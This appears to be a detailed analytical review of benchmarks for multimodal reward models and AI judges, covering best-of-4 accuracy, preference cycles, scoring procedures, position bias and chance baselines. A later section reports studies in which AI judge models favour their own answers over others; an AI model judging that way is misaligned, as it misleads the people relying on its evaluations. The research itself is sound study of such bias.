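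Hu and colleagues argue that most cycles are noise, since removing them improved results on every task they tried. This is persuasive for their data. GPT-4o, evaluating ten answers, produced at least one cycle on 64% of a set of coding problems, and differences of taste are unlikely to explain many of those cycles because code either passes its tests or fails them. The argument is less persuasive for 1,116 people judging open-ended answers about videos, who may reasonably disagree about how much detail an answer needs.

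The 22% also doesn't estimate how many votes were wrong. If people voted on each pair of three answers by tossing a coin, half of their votes would be wrong on average, but a cycle would form only a quarter of the time. Deleting one of the three votes in each cycle would remove about 8% of all votes.

### Pairs with no arrow

The 497 questions have about 85,000 pairs of answers (497 × 171), but the merged graphs have only 57,998 arrows, so at least 32% of pairs had no arrow even before the method deleted any. For each of these pairs, either nobody compared the two answers, the crowdworkers called a tie, or their votes cancelled out. There were enough comparisons to cover every pair once, so ties were probably common, but Yang and colleagues don't report how many there were.

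After the deletions, about 53% of pairs still had an arrow. A pair doesn't need an arrow if other votes settle its order. If B beats A and A beats C, then B ranks above C even without an arrow between them. But if A and B both beat C and there is no arrow between A and B, the orders A, B, C and B, A, C fit the votes equally well, so the choice of first place is arbitrary.

Hu and colleagues rank answers by how many others each can reach by following arrows, most first, and break ties alphabetically. Here A and B can each reach only C, so A would come first because of its label. If the labels were system names, this tie-break would consistently favour systems whose names come earlier in the alphabet. Yang and colleagues say they used a topological sort, which produces an order that agrees with all the arrows, but they don't say how they chose when several orders were valid.

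For each question, the best-of-4 test depends on the three pairs that match the top answer against a rival. If the surviving arrows were spread evenly, all three pairs would have an arrow in only about 15% of questions (0.53 cubed). In the other questions, the top place would depend at least partly on indirect comparisons or an arbitrary choice. The real share of questions with all three arrows could be higher than 15%, because arrows are more likely to survive between answers that differ greatly in quality.

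### The highest score a perfect judge could get

If two answers tie for best on 20% of questions, a perfect judge will score only 90% on average, because it will match the reference on about half of the ties. If the reference also puts a worse answer first on another 10% of questions, the judge will disagree with it on all of those, and its average score will fall to 80%.

Reference errors also lower the scores of imperfect judges. Let $q$ be the share of questions on which the reference has the right answer first, and let $t$ be the share on which the judge picks the right answer. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the reference's and fall evenly on the three other candidates, its expected score is

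$$qt + \frac{(1-q)(1-t)}{3}$$

The second term covers questions on which the judge and the reference happen to make the same mistake. The table shows the true accuracy this formula gives for a judge that scores 52%, roughly the best published result on MR²Bench-Video.

| Reference has the right answer first ($q$) | Score of a perfect judge | True accuracy of a judge that scores 52% |
|---|---|---|
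| 100% | 100% | 52% |
| 90% | 90% | 56% |
| 80% | 80% | 62% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 60% | 83% |

A score of 52% could therefore come from a mediocre judge scored against an accurate reference, or from a good judge scored against an inaccurate one. For images, however, GPT-5's score of about 87% would be very unlikely under the same assumptions unless the reference ranked the right answer first on at least roughly 87% of questions.

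The assumption that the two sets of mistakes are unrelated may be wrong. If crowdworkers and a judge both tend to overrate long answers, the judge will match some of the reference's mistakes and be marked correct for them, so it could even outscore a perfect judge.

### How often annotators agree

The best way to estimate $q$ would be to compare the reference ranking with new annotators' choices on some of the same answers. Yang and colleagues report no such comparison for either benchmark, and no rate of agreement between annotators.

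The overall ratings of systems give only a rough idea of how consistent the votes are. Clark and colleagues rate Gemini 2.5 Pro highest, at 1096, and the small open model PLM-3B lowest, at 841. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means crowdworkers would prefer Gemini's answer about 81% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The ratings don't show how much of the other 19% would come from mistakes or differences in taste, and how much from questions on which PLM-3B gave the better answer.

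The rate at which crowdworkers agree on the same pair of answers could provide an estimate of how reliable a single vote is. If two crowdworkers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will agree on 68% of pairs, leaving ties aside. The existing data may be enough for this estimate. If every pair received one vote before any received a second, about 9,000 pairs have two votes, which would be enough to estimate the agreement rate to within about one percentage point.

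## How a reward model chooses among four candidates

A reward model can pick the best of four answers by scoring each one separately, comparing them two at a time, choosing from one prompt that contains all four, or scoring all four together in a single pass. The procedure affects how much compute is needed and can change the result. On the same 240 image questions, R1-Reward scores 58.8% with one procedure and 40.0% with another.

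| Procedure | Model runs for N answers | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scoring | N | 4 | 16 |
| All pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 6 | 120 |
| Direct choice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint scoring | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A run that ends in a score takes one pass through the network, while a run that ends in a written verdict takes a further pass for every token the judge writes. A judge that reasons at length before each verdict must therefore do so six times to compare all pairs.

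### Scoring each answer separately

In independent scoring, the model receives the image or video, the question and one answer, formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and outputs a score. The program repeats this for the other three answers and picks the answer with the highest score. IXC-2.5-Reward and Skywork-VL-Reward, two discriminative models with about 7 billion parameters each, work this way. MM-RLHF-Reward also generates critiques, so it needs eight runs for four answers.

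General vision-language models can also score answers one at a time. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge to give a short explanation and then a score from 1 to 10.

An answer's score does not depend on the other candidates or on its position in a list, so adding a fifth candidate takes only one more run. The drawback is that the model cannot compare answers. To score answer A below B in the tea example, it has to detect that A leaves out the spoon without seeing B. If B were in the same prompt, its mention of the spoon would make the omission easier to detect.

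### Comparing every pair

Most generative judges compare two answers at a time. For their main results, Yang and colleagues ran each generative judge on all six pairs of answers and picked the answer with the most wins.

With four answers, only one that wins all three of its comparisons can finish alone in first place. The six comparisons produce six wins, and if no answer has more than two, at least two answers must share the lead. Apart from the order of the names, there are four possible outcomes:

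| Wins | Result |
|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | A complete ranking |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | A clear winner, with a cycle among the other three |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | A two-way tie for first |
| 2, 2, 2, 0 | A three-way tie for first |

A program can settle the two-way tie by checking which leader won the comparison between them. That doesn't work for the three-way tie, because the three leaders form a cycle.

Written verdicts can also contradict the reasoning that precedes them, a failure that is impossible when a model outputs only a score. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that their model's reasoning often supported one answer while its verdict named the other. They attribute this to reinforcement learning that rewarded the final verdict without checking the reasoning. To fix it, they added a reward for consistency and used a second model to check whether the reasoning matched the verdict.

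Repeating a comparison and taking the most common verdict can correct some random errors. On VL-RewardBench, a pairwise image benchmark, R1-Reward's improvement over the previous best model grew from 8.4% with one run to 13.5% with five. On Multimodal RewardBench, it grew only from 14.3% to 14.6%. Comparing every pair of four answers five times would take 30 runs.

### Choosing from a single prompt

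In direct choice, the judge receives all four answers in one prompt and names the best. This takes one run and cannot produce a cycle. In a variant, the judge ranks all four answers, and a program can convert the ranking into scores. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) spaces the scores evenly from 1 to −1, so four answers receive 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1. The conversion discards the size of the gaps, so B would lead A by as much as C leads the coffee answer.

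Yang and colleagues tested thirteen judges using both all pairs and direct choice. The table lists best-of-4 accuracy for six of them. LLaVA-Critic is a generative judge trained on images.

| Judge | Images, all pairs | Images, direct | Video, all pairs | Video, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.1% | 87.5% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 70.0% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.8% | 67.5% | 49.9% | 50.9% |
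| InternVL3-78B | 65.0% | 52.1% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| LLaVA-Critic | 56.3% | 56.7% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| R1-Reward | 58.8% | 40.0% | 44.9% | 36.0% |

R1-Reward loses 18.8 points on images and 8.9 on video. A likely reason is that every example in its reinforcement learning had two answers, labeled 1 and 2, so this training never covered choosing among four. However, LLaVA-Critic loses nothing, so training a model as a judge does not by itself make it worse at direct choice.

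InternVL3-78B's loss of 12.9 points on images is harder to explain. Its video score stays at 47.7%, which suggests that the model doesn't have general trouble judging four answers at once. The cause may be something specific to the image test, such as the length of the answers or the format of the verdicts. Yang and colleagues offer no explanation.

Qwen3-VL-32B gains 6.7 points on images, or 16 more correct answers. That gain could be due to chance if changing the procedure altered whether the model was right on more than about 28% of the questions. InternVL3-78B gets 31 fewer questions right and R1-Reward gets 45 fewer, and these losses are too large to plausibly be due to chance.

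The choice of procedure changes the video scores of twelve of the thirteen judges by three points or less, which suggests that comparing all pairs is not what keeps those scores near 50%. But small changes can still affect the order of the leaders. Yang and colleagues' reward model scores 50.7% on video, which is higher than Qwen3-VL-32B's score with all pairs but one question lower than its score with direct choice. On images, InternVL3-78B leads Qwen3-VL-32B by 4.2 points with all pairs but trails it by 15.4 with direct choice.

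### Scoring all four together

Yang and colleagues' reward model combines features of independent scoring and direct choice. It processes all four answers in one pass and gives each a number. The program joins the prompt and answers into one sequence, with a special separator token between answers:

*video and question, answer 1, separator, answer 2, separator, answer 3, separator, answer 4*

The separator marks where each answer ends. At the last token of each answer, the program reads the network's internal representation, which is a list of 2,560 numbers in Molmo2-4B. A small two-layer network turns that list into a score.

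The last token is a natural place to read because Molmo2, like most language models, uses causal attention. Each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token of an answer has access to the whole answer. Averaging over all the answer's tokens worked almost as well, with a mean accuracy of 64.6% across six benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for the last token.

Training raises the score of the best answer relative to the others. If the scores are $r_1, \dots, r_N$, the penalty is the cross-entropy loss

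$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}$$

The fraction is Luce's choice rule with weights $e^{r_i}$. For the tea answers, which score 1.4, 1.1, 0.2 and −2.0, it gives A a 48% chance of being chosen and B a 36% chance. B is the right choice, so the penalty is $-\log 0.36$, or about 1.03. Training would raise B's score and lower the other three, with A's falling the most.

With two answers, the fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred answer wins, so the loss equals the Bradley–Terry penalty. The same formula can therefore handle both preference pairs and longer lists. About 35% of the 436,000 examples in Yang and colleagues' full training set have more than two answers.

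The cross-entropy loss, like best-of-4 accuracy, ignores the human order of the other three answers. The Plackett–Luce model instead uses the full ranking. It applies Luce's rule to choose first place from four answers, second place from the remaining three, and third place from the last two. With the tea scores, the chance of the human order B, A, C, D is 36% × 75% × 90%, or about 24%.

Like the Bradley–Terry formula, the Plackett–Luce formula depends only on differences between scores. It therefore does not provide an absolute reward scale, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists one among the advantages of learning from full rankings.

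Yang and colleagues tried both losses and favour cross-entropy, which averaged 64.8% across six benchmarks, compared with 63.8% for Plackett–Luce. On their own four-answer tests, the two losses performed almost equally, with cross-entropy ahead by two questions on images and behind by one on video. Its higher average comes mostly from VL-RewardBench, where every item has only two answers.

### The effect of order in joint scoring

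Causal attention makes the comparison among answers one-sided. The fourth answer's score can depend on the first three answers, but the first answer's score depends only on the prompt and that answer, as in independent scoring.

Suppose the tea answers appear in the order A, B, C, D. The model computes A's score before it reaches B's mention of the spoon, so B's text cannot lower A's score. If B comes first, the model can use B's text when it scores A. Changing the order could therefore change the scores, and possibly the winner.

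Yang and colleagues shuffled the answers during training so that the model would not learn to favour a position. If the best answer had usually come first, the model could have lowered its penalty by giving high scores to whatever came first. Shuffling removes that incentive, but the model may still choose a different answer when the order changes. Yang and colleagues do not report testing for this. Running each question four times, with every answer appearing once in each position, would show how often the winner changes. Averaging the four sets of scores would reduce the effect of order, but would take as many runs as scoring each answer independently.

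### Joint and independent scoring compared

Yang and colleagues compared joint with independent scoring by training both kinds of model from the same original models on the same 73,000 examples. The table also includes their results for the original models, which had no reward training and were prompted to compare all pairs.

| Starting model | Procedure | MR²Bench-Image | MR²Bench-Video |
|---|---|---|---|
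| Molmo2-4B | Joint scoring | 52.5% | 47.1% |
| Molmo2-4B | Independent scoring | 41.2% | 37.6% |
| Molmo2-4B | Prompted, all pairs | 61.7% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Joint scoring | 58.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Independent scoring | 49.6% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Prompted, all pairs | 60.8% | 47.9% |

On video, joint scoring beats independent scoring by 9.5 points with Molmo2-4B and by 6.9 points with Qwen3-VL-4B. These gaps, of 47 and 34 questions, are too large for the choice of test questions to explain. Yang and colleagues attribute them to the model's ability to compare answers directly.

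The experiment changed the loss as well as the layout, though. The joint models used cross-entropy over all the answers, and the independent models used the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs. An independent scorer could also use cross-entropy, by scoring four answers separately and putting the scores into the same formula. The experiment didn't test this, so some of the gain could be due to the loss. Both kinds of model also used the same training settings, which may have suited joint scoring better.

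Other independent scorers do much better than the ones in this experiment. On the same video questions, Skywork-VL-Reward reaches 46.7% and IXC-2.5-Reward reaches 48.7%, more than either joint model in the table. So 37.6% is a weak baseline for independent scoring. These two scorers are larger and learned from different data, however, so their results don't show that the two procedures are equally good.

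With Qwen3-VL-4B, joint scoring answers two fewer video questions correctly than simple prompting, so its main advantage there is speed. With Molmo2-4B, joint scoring is 3.9 points more accurate than prompting on video but 9.2 points less accurate on images. Training on the full 436,000 examples raises the Molmo2-4B joint model to 50.7% on video and 62.5% on images, where it answers two more questions correctly than the untrained model.

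### The cost of reading a video four times

Most of the savings from joint scoring come from processing the image or video only once. If a video and its question take up 12,000 tokens and each answer takes 100, independent scoring processes 4 × 12,100 = 48,400 tokens, while joint scoring processes 12,000 + 400 = 12,400, or 3.9 times fewer. If an image and its question take up 1,000 tokens and each answer takes 300, joint scoring processes only 2.4 times fewer.

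Yang and colleagues found similar reductions in time and computation for Molmo2-4B with four answers. On video, joint scoring was up to 3.9 times faster than independent scoring and reduced computation by a factor of up to 4.0. On images, it was about 2.0 times faster and reduced computation by a factor of about 2.3. In a separate test on 30 videos, as the number of answers rose from 2 to 16, the time for joint scoring stayed almost constant, while the time for independent scoring grew proportionally. They did not test accuracy with more than four answers.

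The savings depend on how a model represents images and video. Molmo2's inputs averaged 12,539 tokens on the video benchmarks and 2,636 on the image benchmarks. Qwen3-VL's inputs were longer on the image benchmarks (4,896 tokens) than on the video benchmarks (2,180), because that model allows far more tokens for a single image than for a video frame.

An independent scorer could also avoid much of the repeated work. With causal attention, the network's results for the video and question are the same whichever answer follows, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for all four answers. The measured savings are therefore relative to a conventional independent scorer, which reprocesses the video and question for each answer.

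### One judge, two scores

Two research teams using the same procedure can get very different results for the same judge. VideoRewardBench has two answers per question, so a judge that guesses should score about 50%. Zhang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, report that R1-Reward averages 38.4% across its five categories, while Yang and colleagues report 61.2% for the same average. For LLaVA-Critic, Zhang and colleagues report the higher score.

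| Judge | VideoRewardBench paper | MR²Bench paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% | 63.2% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 60.4% | 62.9% |
| InternVL3-78B | 58.4% | 58.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 57.7% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.9% | 55.3% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 54.4% | 57.1% |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 51.6% | 52.2% |
| LLaVA-Critic (7B) | 56.9% | 14.7% |
| R1-Reward | 38.4% | 61.2% |

The two teams' scores differ by less than three points for seven of the nine judges, so the teams probably used the same questions and labels. The two exceptions are generative judges with specialised training, and such judges often have their own prompt and verdict formats.

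Neither paper explains the discrepancy. The most likely cause is missing or unreadable verdicts, which cannot count as correct and so can pull a score far below 50%. Poor judgment or blurry frames would only push a judge toward 50%, as would always choosing the first answer, because Zhang and colleagues shuffled the order. When their program could not extract a verdict, they passed the output to another model, which could classify it as a win for either answer, a tie or "unknown". If R1-Reward was right in 61.2% of the cases where it gave a verdict, an overall score of 38.4% would mean that about 37% of its outputs had no usable verdict.

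The effect of repeated runs fits this explanation. R1-Reward gained 14.3 points when Zhang and colleagues took a majority vote over nine runs instead of using one, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built from, gained 5.5. With only one run, a missing verdict makes the model fail the whole question, but with nine runs it usually matters little. Voting also corrects random errors, though, so the gain does not prove this explanation.

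The case is stronger for LLaVA-Critic's 14.7%. It got 5 of 351 safety pairs right (1.4%) in Yang and colleagues' test, compared with 77.5% in Zhang and colleagues' test. Yang and colleagues attribute its weakness on video to its image-only training, which could explain a score near 50% but not one near zero. Unread verdicts are a more plausible explanation than a program that read every verdict backward, because in that case LLaVA-Critic's true average would be about 85%, far above any other judge's. Until someone publishes the raw outputs, neither paper's score for these two judges is a safe basis for comparison.

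### Position bias and repeated voting

Position bias affects any procedure that puts several answers in one prompt, and comparing all pairs can hide it. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer in the prompt, and the program always lists the answers in the order A, B, C, D. A then wins three comparisons, B two, C one and D none. The result is a complete ranking with no cycles, but it reflects only the order in which the program listed the answers. Asking about each pair in both orders would expose the bias, but would take twelve runs instead of six.

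Wei and colleagues measure position bias in VURB, their benchmark of 2,100 pairs of answers about videos. Each judge compares every pair up to eight times, with the two answers in random order. The bias is the difference between how often the judge picks the first answer and how often it picks the second. With eight runs, the bias ranges from 20.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 45.6% for Flex-Judge, a model trained on text alone.

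The measured bias falls as the number of runs rises. For R1-Reward, it drops from 43.3% with two runs to 30.9% with eight. Wei and colleagues conclude that voting reduces position bias, but part of the drop may come from how they calculated the bias. If they calculated the difference for each pair and then averaged, a judge that chose at random, favouring neither position, would show a bias of 50% with two runs and 27% with eight. A difference calculated over all the runs together should stay about the same however many runs there are. They don't say how they averaged.

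### The score of a judge that guesses

VURB counts a question as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in more than half of its runs. With an even number of runs, a tie counts as wrong, which lowers the score a judge can get by guessing.

Suppose a judge tosses a coin in each of $V$ runs, where $V$ is even. The chance of a tied vote is

$$T = \frac{1}{2^V}\binom{V}{V/2}$$

When the vote isn't tied, the better answer and the worse one are equally likely to win, so the judge's expected score is $(1 - T)/2$. With two runs, both votes can be right, both can be wrong, or they can split in either of two ways. Only the first of these four equally likely results counts as correct, so the expected score is 25%.

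| Runs | Chance of a tie | Score from guessing | Flex-Judge | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% | 32.7% | 59.4% |
| 6 | 31.3% | 34.4% | 35.9% | 61.8% |
| 8 | 27.3% | 36.3% | 37.3% | 62.9% |

Flex-Judge stays within 1.5 points of the coin-tossing score throughout. Its 37.3% is about what guessing would produce under this rule, though it would be far worse than chance if chance were 50%. The rule also accounts for some of the improvement that Wei and colleagues attribute to repeated voting. GPT-5.2 gains 10.1 points from two runs to eight, while a coin-tossing judge would gain 11.3.

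This penalty doesn't apply to independent scorers, because they give the same scores every time and so never split their votes. Guessing still earns them 50%. Suppose two judges each know the better answer on 30% of questions and guess on the rest. An independent scorer would get 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 65%. A judge that compares the answers in eight runs would get 30% + 0.363 × 70%, or about 55%, which is ten points lower solely because of the scoring rule.

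In their main comparisons, Wei and colleagues describe two models as only narrowly above a 50% random baseline: MiMo-VL-7B, a general model that compares pairs, and Skywork-VL-Reward, which scores each candidate independently. That baseline is right for Skywork-VL-Reward but not for MiMo-VL-7B. The table applies the usual correction for guessing to five VURB scores, using the right baseline for each procedure. VideoDRM and VideoGRM are Wei and colleagues' own discriminative and generative models.

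| Judge | Procedure | VURB score | Score from guessing | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoDRM | Independent | 63.8% | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | Pairs, 8 runs | 62.9% | 36.3% | 42% |
| VideoGRM | Pairs, 8 runs | 59.3% | 36.3% | 36% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | Independent | 58.9% | 50% | 18% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | Pairs, 8 runs | 56.4% | 36.3% | 32% |

VideoDRM has the highest published score of the five but falls to fourth after the correction. The corrected order is only approximate, because real judges do not guess at random independently in each run. A judge that made the same arbitrary choice in all eight runs would be right half the time and incur no penalty. A judge that always picked the first answer would score zero if each answer came first in exactly four runs, because every vote would be tied.

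Giving half credit for a tied vote would restore a 50% baseline in all these cases. Wei and colleagues don't report how many votes were tied, so readers can't tell from the published scores whether their independent scorer is better than their pairwise judge.

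## Image and video scores compared

Yang and colleagues ran 19 judges on both benchmarks, and all of them scored lower on video than on images, by 15 points on average. The benchmarks also differ in their questions, candidates and labels, so this drop does not measure how much harder video is to judge. Among open models, the average drop disappears when the comparison uses only the image questions that most resemble the video ones.

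### The same judges on both benchmarks

The table gives best-of-4 accuracy for ten of the judges. All the scores date from April 2026, and the generative judges compared all pairs.

| Judge | Images | Video | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.1% | 50.1% | 37.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 49.1% | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 52.3% | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 49.7% | 21.5 |
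| InternVL3-78B | 65.0% | 47.7% | 17.3 |
| Yang and colleagues' model (Molmo2-4B) | 62.5% | 50.7% | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.8% | 49.9% | 10.9 |
| R1-Reward | 58.8% | 44.9% | 13.9 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 55.0% | 48.7% | 6.3 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 52.9% | 46.7% | 6.2 |

Strong judges' scores differ widely on images but very little on video. The ten highest image scores run from 60.4% to 87.1%. The ten highest video scores run from 47.7% to 52.3%, a range of 4.6 points, and the margin of error on a single score is about ±4.4 points. GPT-5 leads IXC-2.5-Reward by 32 points on images but by only 1.4 points (seven of 495 questions) on video.

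Yang and colleagues describe their model as state of the art on both benchmarks. It has the highest video score in their main table, 50.7%, but Gemini 3 Flash, whose results are only in an appendix, got eight or nine more questions right, depending on the procedure. That lead is too small to show which model is better. On images, their model scores highest among the dedicated reward models, but InternVL3-78B and all the commercial models beat it.

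*PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested several newer models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, as judges of answers about video. It used different questions and pairs of answers, so its results can't be added to this table.

### Image scores by type of question

Judges are much more accurate on some of the three image categories than on others. The last row gives the average for the 15 open-weight judges.

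| Judge | Visual question answering | Visual reasoning | Safety | Video benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 87.5% | 93.8% | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 76.2% | 80.0% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 49.7% |
| InternVL3-78B | 48.8% | 68.8% | 77.5% | 47.7% |
| Yang and colleagues' model | 56.2% | 55.0% | 76.2% | 50.7% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 42.5% | 65.0% | 57.5% | 48.7% |
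| Average of 15 open judges | 45.5% | 58.4% | 69.3% | 45.3% |

The video questions cover actions, visual details and the order of events, so visual question answering is the closest image category. The open judges average almost the same score on that category as on video, and IXC-2.5-Reward scores six points higher on video. Some video questions also require reasoning, and if the comparison includes visual reasoning as well, the open judges score about seven points lower on video than on images, on average.

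Safety questions raise the image scores, but the video benchmark's list of topics doesn't include them. They seem to be easier for both images and video. On VideoRewardBench, the pairwise video benchmark, GPT-5 ranks 84.6% of safety pairs correctly but only 57.4% of pairs of short answers about what a video shows.

The commercial judges still do worse on video than on visual question answering, by 30 points for GPT-5, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drops for Claude and Gemini are uncertain because each image category has so few questions. Averaging the scores of 15 open judges does not remove this uncertainty, because they all judged the same 80 questions.

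### How closely the candidates match

Four answers drawn at random from the image pool include at least one from its two 2023 models, Qwen-7B and LLaVA-7B, 79% of the time. If a judge can always rule those answers out, it has fewer left to choose from.

Suppose a judge ranks the best answer above any one modern rival 75% of the time and never picks an answer from a 2023 model. Luce's rule gives these results:

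| Answers from 2023 models | Share of draws | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 50% |
| One | 57% | 60% |
| Two | 21% | 75% |

The judge would average 61%, compared with 50% if all four answers came from modern systems. The two old models would therefore add 11 points, which is about the size of the entire drop for both Qwen3-VL-32B and Yang and colleagues' own model.

The video pool also has weak systems, but they make up a smaller share of it. At least one of the two lowest-rated of its 19 systems, PLM-3B and PLM-8B, appears in 39% of random draws of four. Many of the others are close in strength. Clark and colleagues published separate human ratings for question answering that cover the 18 systems Yang and colleagues name. Seven of the 18 are within 28 Elo points of each other, and with a 28-point gap, people prefer the stronger system's answer about 54% of the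 time. In a random draw of four from the 18, the top two systems are 43 points apart on average, which corresponds to people preferring the stronger system's answer 56% of the time.

Two systems can have similar ratings even when their answers to a particular question differ clearly in quality. Molmo2-8B beat Qwen3-VL-8B in 53% of direct comparisons, which could mean that their answers were equally good throughout or that each was clearly better on about half the questions. There are no comparable ratings for the image pool.

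Islam and Song directly controlled how close the compared answers were in quality. For each question about a collection of videos, a model wrote a correct answer and four altered versions with increasingly serious visual errors. Two open judges became steadily more accurate as the difference in severity between two answers grew. All the questions were about video, so a change of medium cannot explain this effect.

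### Close candidates or poor perception

Best-of-4 accuracy alone cannot distinguish closely matched candidates from a judge that perceives less of the video. Let $g$ be the difference in quality between the best answer and a rival, and let $s$ be the typical size of the judge's errors. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that the judge ranks the best answer above that rival depends only on the ratio $g/s$, so halving the quality gap has exactly the same effect as doubling the judge's errors. If the three rivals are equally good, Luce's rule run backward gives the ratio implied by a best-of-4 accuracy of $a$:

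$$\frac{g}{s} = \ln\frac{3a}{1-a}$$

| Judge | $g/s$ on images | $g/s$ on video | Video as a share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 1.1 | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues' model | 1.6 | 1.1 | 70% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 1.3 | 1.0 | 81% |

Narrower quality gaps between candidates, a uniform loss of perception on video, and random errors in the reference ranking could each explain GPT-5's drop, but none fits IXC-2.5-Reward's score of 48.7% well on its own. If the video candidates were a little over a third as far apart in quality as the image candidates, GPT-5's score would fall as far as it did even if it perceived video perfectly well, but IXC-2.5-Reward's would fall to 35%. A uniform loss of perception would also lower IXC-2.5-Reward's score too far. Enough random errors in the reference ranking to bring GPT-5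 down to 50% would bring IXC-2.5-Reward down to about 37%.

An uneven mix of questions could produce the pattern. If the best answer were obvious to every judge on a third of the video questions, and every judge had to guess among four answers on the rest, they would all average 50% regardless of ability. On some of the questions where they guessed, the answers could be equally good. On others, the answers could differ in a detail that every judge missed, such as the spoon in the tea video. GPT-5's drop could also be unusually large because something raised its image score in particular.

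### Judges that wrote some of the answers

One possible cause is that GPT-5 wrote some of the answers it judged. Its own answer should be among the four answers on about 50% of image questions and 21% of video questions, given the sizes of the two candidate pools.

A judge that picks its own answer may be biased, or its answer may be the best. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, tried to separate bias from quality. They had 12 vision-language models write a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images, then had every model score all 54,000 captions. They adjusted the scores for how high each judge tended to score overall and for how highly the judges as a group rated each model's captions.

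After this adjustment, all 12 models still favoured their own captions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so relatively strongly. Models within some families also seemed to favour each other, which matters here because GPT-5 Mini is in the image pool. Koyama and colleagues tested GPT-4o but not GPT-5, and they measured the preference in standard deviations, which can't be converted into points of best-of-4 accuracy.

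Reasoning at length does not seem to stop models from favouring their own answers. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used text answers, two reasoning models gave their own answers higher win rates than the reference judgments did. However, *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for judges to be more lenient toward their own model family. Its judges decided whether responses were acceptable, which may depend less on taste than choosing a favourite does.

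An extreme case puts a rough limit on how much self-preference could raise GPT-5's score. Suppose that without it, GPT-5 would score 73% on images, like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose also that people ranked GPT-5's answer first whenever it was among the four, and that GPT-5 always picked it. GPT-5 would then score 100% on the half of the questions that included its answer and 73% on the other half, or 86.5% overall, which is almost exactly its real score.

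On video, the same habit of preferring its own answers would lower GPT-5's score. People rated GPT-5 11th of 21 systems at answering questions about videos, so its answer is probably the best of four only about a quarter of the time. If it always picked its own answer, it would lose about five points overall. At most, self-preference could therefore account for about half of GPT-5's 37-point drop.

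The real effect is probably much smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B also judged image questions that included their own answers, and neither came close to GPT-5's score. But self-preference raises a judge's score only when people like its answers too, and Yang and colleagues don't report how people ranked the eight systems.

GPT-5's existing verdicts would be enough for a simple check for self-preference. If its accuracy stayed near 87% on the roughly 120 image questions without a GPT-5 answer, self-preference would not be the explanation. Also excluding questions with a GPT-5 Mini answer would leave about 50. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, measures self-preference from full rankings. It compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give that answer, so a model isn't penalised for writing good answers.

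### Drops on other benchmarks

Yang and colleagues also tested judges on pairwise benchmarks. The table compares the average results on three image benchmarks (VL-RewardBench, Multimodal RewardBench and MM-RLHF-RewardBench) with the results on VideoRewardBench.

| Judge | Image pairs | Video pairs | Drop on pairs | Drop on MR²Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 68.2% | 2.3 | 37.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.3% | 67.5% | 4.8 | 23.8 |
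| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.5% | 63.2% | 11.3 | 21.5 |
| Yang and colleagues' model | 82.6% | 66.3% | 16.3 | 11.8 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 69.3% | 57.1% | 12.2 | 6.3 |

The judges whose scores drop most on MR²Bench drop least on pairs. GPT-5's image average includes a surprisingly low 64.6% on Multimodal RewardBench, but without that result its drop on pairs would still be only about five points.

The best evidence that video is harder is that all 18 judges in Yang and colleagues' main table score lower on VideoRewardBench than their average on the three image benchmarks. VideoRewardBench has different questions, answers and labels from MR²Bench-Video, so a flaw in one wouldn't explain both results. Zhang and colleagues also report close scores for strong judges in the original VideoRewardBench tests of September 2025, with 63.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

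Islam and Song's results show that judges can fall well short of people on video. Their annotators agreed with the intended preference on 93.0% of a sample of 152 pairs, while the best judge reached 75.4% on the full set of 630. Unreliable labels are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap. But this test is much harder than a question about a short clip, because each judge had only 128 frames from a collection of about 100 hours of video, and Islam and Song had removed every pair that two weaker judges both got right.

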